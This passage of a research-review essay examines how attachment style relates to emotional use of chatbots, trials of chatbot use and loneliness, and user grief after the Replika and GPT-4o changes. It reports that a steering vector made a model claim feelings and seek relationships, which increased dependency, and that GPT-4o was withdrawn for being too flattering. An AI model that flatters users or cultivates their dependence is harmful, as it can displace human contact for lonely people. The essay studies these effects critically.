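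Users with more attachment anxiety were more likely to find ChatGPT easier than people to share personal struggles with, to feel understood, and to feel relieved afterwards. The correlation between anxiety and this "emotional engagement" was .40. Of two randomly chosen users, the more anxious one would also be the more emotionally engaged about 63% of the time. After controlling for age, gender and frequency of use, the two attachment dimensions explained a further 13.5% of the variation in engagement, and anxiety accounted for almost all of that.

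Anxious users also trusted ChatGPT's information more, and more often said it had changed how they wrote or learned. They didn't report significantly more concern about relying on it too heavily, though the only question on this was about relying on it for tasks.

The differences were much less visible in the chat histories. Anxious people didn't send more messages than others. Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and 100 from ten highly avoidant ones. Both groups mostly wanted technical or homework help (59% and 77% of messages). Thirteen of the anxious group's messages counted as self-expression, compared with seven of the avoidant group's. One anxious user wrote "Can you please love me?", while the avoidant examples included a request for a list of hobbies. But a difference of six messages between two groups of ten people could easily be due to chance.

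Users' language in ordinary conversations is related to attachment anxiety, but far too weakly to judge individuals. Anxious users tended to use more emotional words (a correlation of .31), more words such as "I" and "me" (.28), and more language about the future (.28). Avoidance was not reliably related to language. Someone who used emotional words to guess whether a person was in the more anxious half of users would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues do not claim to identify individuals, but they warn that better tools might, which would be a risk to privacy.

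It's also uncertain whether the ordinary messages contributed to the correlation. The researchers averaged each person's language across all of their short messages, so a few messages about a lost boyfriend could have produced the correlation even if the homework questions looked the same as everyone else's. Repeating the analysis on the homework questions alone would settle this.

### How strong is the link with anxiety?

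Heng and Zhang (2025) found a stronger link in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese survey of 504 adults with an average age of 22 or 23. (The abstract gives the number as fifty-four, evidently a misprint.) Attachment anxiety correlated at .50 with feeling emotionally attached to the AI and at .48 with problematic use, which includes trying to cut down and failing.

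Heng and Zhang argue that anxious people become emotionally attached to the AI and that this attachment leads to problematic use. They also argue that this process is stronger in people who tend to see AI as humanlike (anthropomorphism). In their first regression, the coefficients were .260 for anxiety and .532 for anthropomorphism. When they added emotional attachment, the coefficient for anxiety fell to .089. The remaining link between anxiety and problematic use appeared only in people who saw AI as especially humanlike.

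The numbers fit this account, but they would fit others too. Everyone answered all the questions at once, so the survey can't show that attachment came before problematic use. The two measures also correlated so highly (.80) that they may largely measure the same thing. If so, it's not very informative that one "explains" the other.

An American survey found almost no link between anxiety and how people see or use chatbots. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, questioned 361 adults who had ever used a chatbot, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Anxious people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans, but the correlation was .15, which means anxiety accounted for about 2% of the variation in that view. Anxiety didn't predict how comforting people found chatbots or how often they used them.

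Wang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation with anxiety, .44, for a very similar item about finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people. A likely reason is that they studied heavy users who were willing to share their chat histories, and anxiety may matter more among people who already use a chatbot a great deal. Age doesn't explain the gap, since Greenwood and Shang found no significant difference between their younger and older groups in how anxiety related to ease. For chatbot users in general, .15 is probably the better estimate.

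None of these surveys fully tests the first prediction, which was about the kind of bond people form. They measured how much comfort or closeness people felt, or how much trouble they had cutting down. An anxious person could feel very close to ChatGPT without worrying about what it thinks of her. Yang and Oshio's scale would be a start towards testing the prediction.

### Do avoidant people keep their distance?

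Wang and colleagues found no sign that avoidant people form distant bonds with chatbots, which would mean confiding less in them and taking less comfort from them. Avoidance had practically no relationship with emotional engagement (a coefficient of .01), though avoidant users did trust ChatGPT's information a little less (−.15). But a study of 168 people can reliably detect only correlations of about .2 or more, so avoidance could still have a small effect on engagement.

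Perhaps a chatbot doesn't feel close enough to make avoidant people pull away. For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates who were in relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. After hearing a short description of the attachment styles, three chose "avoidant" for themselves, three "secure" and one a mixture. One student classed as avoidant said of ChatGPT, "There's no worry about saying the wrong thing". Another generally didn't go to a partner when emotions were highest, but felt able to go to the AI at any time. One student admitted that it might be a "crutch" for avoiding vulnerability with another person.

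Seven students who picked their own attachment labels can't show what avoidant people generally do, but they suggest how the prediction might fail. A man who hates relying on his girlfriend may tell ChatGPT things he would never tell her, because it makes no demands on him. *The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*, a survey of 534 people, linked avoidance to problematic use mainly through social anxiety and found no significant link between avoidance and empathy with the chatbot. So avoidant people may sometimes use chatbots heavily without feeling much warmth towards them.

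### After a breakup

The best evidence on the second prediction comes from a year-long study in which Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the researchers asked participants up to four times how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, including conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. They also asked about major events such as a breakup, a move or a new baby.

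People who had been through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. This counts against the idea that people generally replace a lost partner with a chatbot. It is weaker evidence against the prediction that *insecure* people's use would jump, because the published results don't separate secure from insecure people. Only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time, so a rise among a small group might not show up in the average.

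If someone talks to a chatbot every night for the fortnight after a breakup, the breakup and the conversations will usually fall within the same four-month period, so an analysis that looks for *later* increases would also miss them. Hedrih doesn't list bereavement among the events, so the closest parallel with the widowed people who became more religious remains unexamined.

### Friends, crises and confidence

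No study described here tested whether securely attached people pick up emotional chatbot use from people they trust. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications on chatbot use and dependence and listed correlates ranging from low self-esteem to procrastination, but not what a user's friends or family do. Researchers could easily ask about this, and it might matter more than personality for a habit this new.

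Some people with human support turn to chatbots in a crisis, as the fourth prediction requires. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes people who used one during a mental health crisis, often after a conflict with someone close to them, and some had a regular therapist. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reviews research in which other users reported downloading companion apps because they lived alone or had been injured. But having a therapist doesn't make someone securely attached, and neither paper shows whether secure people went back to human support sooner than insecure people.

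One securely attached student in Lin and Hou's study said they used AI to gather their thoughts but wouldn't let it replace conversations with a partner. Attachment theory expects this of a secure person, but the students were describing their usual habits rather than what they do in a crisis.

Wang and colleagues' results are weak evidence against the fifth prediction, although they appear to contradict it. Anxious users reported slightly greater gains in what the researchers called "self-efficacy" (confidence in one's own abilities), while avoidant users reported smaller ones. But the questions asked whether people felt more capable *with ChatGPT's assistance*, worked more efficiently and approached learning differently. Someone could agree with all of these and still be afraid to take an exam without ChatGPT. The study also measured how secure people were with their partners, not with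 ChatGPT.

### What else could explain the link?

The most serious alternative to attachment anxiety as an explanation for problematic use is the tendency to see AI as humanlike. In Heng and Zhang's survey, anxiety on its own accounts for about 23% of the differences in problematic use. But their published correlations imply that it adds only about 3 percentage points to what the tendency to see AI as humanlike already explains.

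A survey of 666 Chinese users of companion apps and similar chatbots, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, also found that seeing the AI as humanlike predicted dependence. This perception and how well the AI met people's psychological needs together explained 39% of the differences in dependence. That figure is probably inflated, because the questions about humanlikeness and dependence both covered feeling understood.

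Anxiety may lead people to bond with a chatbot partly by making them more likely to see it as a person. In the gadget study by Bartz and her colleagues, anxious people were more inclined to humanise even an alarm clock. If they bond with ChatGPT because they see it as a person, then controlling for anthropomorphism hides part of anxiety's influence. Or the bond could come first, since people who have confided in a chatbot for months may start to think of it as alive. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a study that measured anxiety, anthropomorphism and bonding repeatedly.

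The evidence on timing is better for loneliness. In Folk and Dunn's study, people who felt less socially connected tended to increase their social use of chatbots over the next four months. But loneliness can also follow use. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which people assigned to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days reported feeling lonelier than a comparison group. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that Dong and others' meta-analysis of 21 papers found links in both directions. So when a single survey finds that chatbot users are lonely, we can't assume the loneliness came first.

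Greenwood and Shang found in their survey that loneliness (.11) and anxiety (.15) each weakly predicted finding chatbots easier than humans. They analysed the two separately, so we don't know whether anxiety would still make a difference among equally lonely people.

Neuroticism, a general tendency towards worry and low mood, is another possible explanation. In the study of 103 Chinese companion-app users that PsyPost describes, more neurotic people felt closer to their companions. So did people high in openness to experience, but they tended to treat the relationship as a kind of play, which doesn't sound like making up for missing security. The three main surveys of attachment anxiety didn't control for neuroticism, so it may account for some of the effect attributed to attachment.

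Heavy use for work is a weaker alternative explanation for the link between anxiety and bonding with a chatbot. Someone who has an assistant open all day has more chances to start confiding in it by accident, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which frequent users of AI companions were more attached to them. But heavy use could explain the link only if anxious people were heavier users, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Greenwood and Shang found that they were.

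Some people confide in a chatbot because they can't get a therapist. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes users who can't afford health care, who are saving up for therapy, or who say nobody in their culture understands mental health. For them, the chatbot replaces a service as much as a relationship. Anxious people may well want therapy more than others do, so a shortage of affordable care could explain part of the correlation. It can't explain all emotional use, since people with therapists use chatbots too. The attachment surveys could have tested this explanation by including a question about whether people had tried and failed to get care.

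The chatbot's behavior may also partly explain who bonds with it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with people. Relationship-seeking versions made people more comfortable disclosing personal information and more likely to want to discuss their problems with the AI between sessions. The effect was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. If anxious people choose warmer products, or prompt an assistant to be warmer, survey results will make the product's effect look like an effect of their personality.

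### Correspondence or compensation?

Even if every rival explanation were ruled out, a correlation between anxiety and chatbot use wouldn't show which attachment process was at work. Take Owen, the anxious man who talks to his assistant for two hours a night after his girlfriend leaves. Under the correspondence hypothesis, he seeks reassurance from the assistant because he does so with everyone he feels close to. Under the compensation hypothesis, he does so because she has gone and he has no one else to turn to. Both hypotheses predict that anxious people will use chatbots more for comfort. None of the 22 empirical studies in Yan's review supported a firm causal model, so they can't show which hypothesis is right.

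Asking people whether they have enough human support partly measures their anxiety, because anxious people tend to doubt that others will be there for them. Someone might report having nobody even though three friends would welcome a call. To separate anxiety from a lack of support, researchers need to change how much support is actually available and see what people do.

Researchers could ask each participant to bring a close friend to the laboratory. Each participant would prepare a speech to give in front of strangers, which most people find stressful, and would have half an hour beforehand with their usual chatbot. A coin toss would decide whether they could also message the friend. The researchers would record how much comfort each person sought from the chatbot, how often they asked for the same reassurance again, and how much they believed its answers.

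| Result | Process it supports |
|---|---|
| People seek more comfort from the chatbot when the friend is unavailable, and the increase is largest in insecure people. | Compensation |
| Anxious people keep asking for the same reassurance and doubting it, whether or not the friend is available. | Correspondence |

Both processes could operate at once, as with believers and God. The researchers should also measure neuroticism, loneliness and anthropomorphism beforehand, and randomly vary how warm the chatbot is. Otherwise they couldn't separate the effects of what an anxious person already feels and believes from the effects of the chatbot.

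Half an hour in a laboratory can't reveal a lasting habit, so a second study would have to follow people through real losses. It could recruit several thousand people in new relationships, many of which will end within a year, and measure their attachment patterns at the start. Short weekly questions would catch a two-week burst of use that a survey every four months might miss. After the breakups, the researchers could compare secure and insecure people with each other and with similar people who hadn't lost a partner. They could also test the third and fourth predictions by asking which friends and relatives confided in chatbots and by continuing for at least six months after each breakup.

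It would be especially informative to see what happened when people like Owen met someone new. If compensation explained their chatbot use, it should fall once they had a partner they could rely on. If correspondence explained it, they might keep asking the chatbot whether they were loved, and ask the new partner too.

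## What does the bond do to users over weeks and months?

A secure base should make people more capable on their own. So far, there is much better evidence that chatbots comfort people than that they make them more capable. A single conversation often makes someone less lonely, but most trials that ran for several weeks have found no lasting benefit, and the largest found harm. Hardly anyone has measured whether users become bolder, though one experiment that came close to measuring this had encouraging results.

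### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026), in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had rehearsed were more likely to have the conversation. Rehearsing made no difference to how people rated the real conversation, so chatbots' tendency to be overly positive didn't seem to set them up for disappointment.

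These people had a hard conversation with another person, away from the screen, which is what a secure base is supposed to make easier, but the experiment doesn't show that a bond with the chatbot helped them. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the rehearsal mainly helped people work out how to start, and a good list of opening lines might do the same. To show that the bond helped, researchers would have to find that rehearsing with a familiar chatbot works better than with an unfamiliar one. They would also need to check whether people could start the next hard conversation without help.

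### Fifteen minutes with a companion

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the loneliness experiments mentioned earlier. People talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and reported how lonely they felt. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness a little. A friendly, upbeat one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, according to De Freitas's later review. The benefit appeared again when people talked to the chatbot daily for a week.

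The other person in these experiments was a stranger whom participants met for only 15 minutes, which makes for a weak comparison. A two-week trial at UBC made a stronger one by giving people time to get to know each other. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-year students text a randomly chosen fellow student every day, text a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or keep a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot eased negative moods but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

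The comparison wasn't quite even. The student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and De Freitas points out that it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Few of the students were severely lonely, so the chatbot may not have had much loneliness to relieve. But the chance of running into your texting partner at lunch is a real advantage of people over chatbots, and we would learn less about everyday life from a trial that removed it.

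Two other trials gave different results. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion did better emotionally than students given no app. But people who receive an app meant to make them feel better may report feeling better partly because they expect to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. With so few participants, the researchers would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

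### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, this time of a general-purpose assistant. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

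The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice and topic affected loneliness and emotional dependence in some circumstances, and news reports repeated this. The revised version, from October 2025, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, though people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to fare worse.

Neither result shows whether ChatGPT is good or bad for people. Everyone in the trial used it, so the trial could only compare different ways of using it. Participants also chose how much extra time to spend with it, so a miserable week may have led someone both to use ChatGPT more and to report feeling lonely at the end of the month. With about 327 people per topic, the trial could also have missed a small effect of conversation topic.

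In a later analysis, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a change in whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Participants answered this question at the start and end of the month, and at the start they preferred humans.

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
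| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Participants were randomly assigned to personal or non-personal conversations, so the difference between the groups probably does come from what they talked about. Shi and colleagues stress that nobody had told ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter. They also concede that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. Someone who has spent a month confiding in ChatGPT for a study may be more likely to say she prefers it, even if she still confides in her sister as much as before.

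Still, the fall in people's preference for human support is the opposite of what we would expect from a secure base. If the conversations had made people more confident about dealing with others, that preference should have held steady or risen.

### Comfort by accident

Shi and colleagues argue that most people don't set out to get emotional support from an AI. A worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about the colleague who will receive it. A patient preparing questions for the doctor reveals that she is frightened. The assistant's kind response pleasantly surprises her, and the next time she is frightened she may go to it first. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendship at work, where two people collaborate for months before one mentions a divorce.

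They call the second half of this process "path dependence", which means that earlier choices make some later ones easier. A friend may be asleep, busy or tired of the subject. They argue that once someone has found an AI assistant that is always available and never tires of the subject, going back to the friend feels harder than it did before.

Emotional support is a common use of general-purpose assistants. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for it, and company reports that put it at roughly 3% of all conversations. But these figures don't show how many people began relying on an assistant for comfort without meaning to, because they include people who sought it deliberately, such as someone who opens ChatGPT because she can't stop crying. Better evidence comes from a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions,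 which suggests that many hadn't been looking for a companion.

The 28-day trial is better evidence for path dependence than for the claim that users start seeking comfort by accident. The researchers told one group to talk about personal matters, so those people didn't start doing so by accident. The non-personal group had the most ordinary task, and its preferences barely changed. Researchers could test the claim more directly by asking users for their chat histories and finding the first message in which each person sought comfort. If Shi and colleagues are right, that message should usually come in the middle of a conversation about something else.

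If many people start confiding in chatbots by accident, attachment anxiety may matter less for who starts than for who continues.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the most detailed trial, the one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, to test whether a chatbot's warmth could itself produce a bond. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and cold. The researchers varied the strength of this behaviour across five settings from −1 to +1.

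About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a version that remembered earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues distinguished "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the urge to go back to it. Addiction researchers use this distinction because some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy much. The team measured liking by asking how likeable and engaging each conversation was. Their main measure of wanting, which roughly captures separation distress, was how strongly people agreed each Friday that they were sad their conversations for the week were over.

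People's liking for the warm versions faded. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Wanting, however, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week overall, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

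These participants felt less understood each week, especially by the warm versions. Long-term couples may also find each other less exciting and miss each other more, but they usually feel better understood as time goes on.

The general rise in sadness is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine. Losing the routine may explain much of the rise, but it can't explain why the warm versions produced more sadness than the cold ones, since everyone was paid the same.

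The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. By the same classification, wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If these changes were independent, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that, if anything, wanting and liking tended to move together rather than separate.

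The comparison between versions is more convincing. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When the topics were also emotional, there was about one more for every 11 people.

At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Some were just being polite, since the coldest version of the AI also received many goodbyes. But those who said goodbye had been much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't (66 points versus 36). The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once.

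The warm versions improved mood just after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, people who had used warm and cold versions showed no detectable difference in emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimate made a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. People who had discussed emotional topics did slightly worse than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, since the people who discussed emotional topics ended up no worse than those who had only one conversation.

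### Compared with ordinary life

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked, for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, giving the researchers the comparison group they needed to test whether chatbots make people lonelier. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the full sample at 12,365 people.

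The people assigned to these conversations ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they found their conversations with AI more pleasant than the comparison group did. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might feed grievances or prolong brooding, which could make people a little less inclined to go out or call someone.

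This is the strongest evidence that regular personal conversations with AI can do harm, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and registered their plan in advance. But the harm may be small. According to their registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, they expected to be able to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the conversations had no effect.

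It's also uncertain how much the AI had to do with it. Spending time every day on your private troubles might make you gloomier whether you tell them to a chatbot or write them in a notebook, and the trial had no comparison group that used notebooks. Many participants would also never have confided in an AI if nobody had asked them to, so the effects may be better or worse for people who choose to do it.

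### People who chose a chatbot themselves

Most studies of real users follow people who wanted a chatbot, which is a weakness because these people differ from those who don't want one. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 40% of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes often or always felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. It also found that 17% of people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, nervousness or back pain used AI this way, compared with 6% of people with none.

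Chatbots may not have caused any of this. Suppose a fifth of the population is often lonely, and lonely people are 2.8 times as likely as others to start using a chatbot, about the ratio CRÉDOC found for people with many complaints. Then 41% of users would often be lonely even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

The same problem affects a 2026 Stanford study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of Character.AI, an app where people design characters and talk to them. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,000 users, and that those with few friends who used the app for company had poorer wellbeing. But people with few friends tend to have poorer wellbeing anyway. The researchers can adjust for how many friends users have, but not for everything else that led them to the app.

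*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial without assigning people to groups. It compared changes in the Reddit posts of people who started using companions such as Replika with changes in the posts of similar people who hadn't. Companion users came to write more about other people and express more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their earlier posts removes some of the differences between the groups, but it can't account for events they hadn't posted about. A recent bereavement, for example, might well lead someone to download Replika and also to write more about loneliness.

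The year-long survey by Folk and Dunn, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, compared people with themselves every four months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. However, this result rested on a single question, and heavier use didn't predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure captures something closer to a person's stable self-image, which a few months with a chatbot shouldn't change much. That is plausible, but the more cautious reading is that the effect is small or depends on the question. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

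The survey can't rule out a third factor that raises chatbot use first and loneliness later. Someone whose marriage is slowly failing might talk to ChatGPT more in March and feel isolated by July. The survey's findings are more credible now that the French trial, which doesn't have this problem, has had results in the same direction.

### How relief can add up to loneliness

The short and long studies can both be right, partly because they ask different questions.

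| Study | When people rated their loneliness | Compared with | How chatbot users fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Just after a chat | Watching YouTube; talking to a stranger | Better than after YouTube, about the same as with a stranger |
| Li and colleagues | After two weeks | Texting a student; a journal | Worse than with a student, about the same as with a journal |
| Fang and colleagues | After four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
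| Fréget and colleagues | After four weeks | Life as usual | Worse |

Owen, the anxious man whose girlfriend left, talks to his assistant for two hours on Friday night and feels better. A researcher who phoned him at eleven would find that the assistant had helped. But without it, he might have been restless enough by nine to phone a friend, and if he spends four Fridays this way, the friend may stop asking him out. Comfort ends the search for company, so if he gets it from an assistant, he may stop looking before he has found anyone to spend time with.

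Researchers call this displacement, and the solitary dinners in the French trial fit it well. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Novelty also matters, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues a warm chatbot lifted users' mood less each week. An experiment that stopped after one session would have overestimated the effect.

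Companies have also replaced many of the models in these studies. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues ran their trial in spring 2025 with a model that was well behind the best at the time. The French participants used whatever they liked in early 2026, so their experience should be closest to that of current users. Newer models might be better listeners, or better at sending people back to their friends, but they might also create stronger bonds. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to 0.28 on the researchers' dial, below the setting of about 0.5 where attachment peaked.

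### When there is nobody else

Average results may be a poor guide for people with little human company. A chatbot does harm when it replaces dinner with friends, but for some people the alternative is an evening alone. The short experiments suggest that using a chatbot is better than that, at least for that evening. In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people described turning to chatbots when they couldn't sleep, after a meeting or before a date. Some wanted to feel less alone, while others wanted a rest from everyone's expectations.

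The benefits can matter a great deal. In the survey of student Replika users mentioned earlier, 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Osmonbekov also describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI and reported less loneliness. The programme had no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway or came from the attention of the people running it. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said of the relief that "it's not nothing", though she doubts that chatbots can replace human relationships.

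Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and there is nothing else. She also says nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further. The Character.AI results are concerning because people with the fewest friends have the most to gain from company and may be the least likely to have someone who notices when they withdraw.

A trial could measure the bond's effects without taking anything away from participants. Many charities that send volunteers to visit isolated people have waiting lists. Researchers could offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of those waiting, then ask everyone six months later how lonely they were and whom they had spoken to that week. They should also record who accepted a volunteer when one became available. If the chatbot had been a secure base, its users should have been at least as willing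 as the others to accept.

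## What happens when the system changes or is withdrawn?

Large numbers of people have twice lost a chatbot they were used to, first when Luka changed Replika and then when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Many users seemed to grieve. Others were angry about spoiled work or wasted subscriptions, and the evidence doesn't always show which reaction a user had.

### Replika, February 2023

Replika's paying subscribers could engage in erotic roleplay with their companions, and roughly half of users described the relationship as romantic. On 3 February 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults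 outside Italy.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Luka hadn't warned anyone, and users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of "heartbreak", and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to their original companions. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, according to Boles.

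### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users found it warm, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation.

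Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI brought the model back only for paying subscribers. In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system might switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

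On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. That figure presumably counts free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people.

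Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version left was from November 2024, so even a user with the technical skill to rebuild her companion would have been talking to an older GPT-4o.

### What people wrote on Reddit

De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. Boles describes the results, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

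| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

People on both forums wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The change was larger for Replika, as we would expect of a product sold for intimacy.

The Replika update almost certainly caused the change in mood on that forum. De Freitas and colleagues studied the same event in 2024 and found no similar rise in negative posts at the same time of year in 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023.

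It's hard to tell from forum posts how many people were grieving. In the 2024 analysis, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day after the update. Many of the later posts must have come from people who had previously posted less or not at all, and unhappy people had the most reason to join in. The share of negative posts can rise this way even if most users feel no different. The size of the rise also depends on how researchers measure it. The daily counts in the 2024 analysis imply that about 25% of posts were already negative before the update, rather than 13%.

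The mental health figures are also easy to misread because they are shares of only the posts that already expressed loss. Among all the Replika posts in the 2024 analysis, the share containing phrases from a list of mental health terms rose from 0.13% to 0.65% (63 posts). About five times as many (321) mentioned a refund. Researchers can't use such a list to distinguish clinical depression from sadness about an update, or to count people who were too unhappy to post.

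De Freitas acknowledges that the posts contain only linguistic signs of distress and that Reddit users tend to be heavy users. He suspects that the strong reactions came partly from users' circumstances, such as having few offline friends, and partly from how companies design the apps.

### Is it still the same individual?

The app still responds after an update, so a user who grieves over the change must feel that the companion she knew is gone. De Freitas and colleagues call this "identity discontinuity" and tested it in experiments.

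Researchers first asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite game character (55) or brand (47), though less than a pet (75). Yet they expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app or car. So their answers about mourning reflected more than annoyance at losing something useful.

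The researchers then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and rejecting. Half of them also read that they could go back to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on average, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

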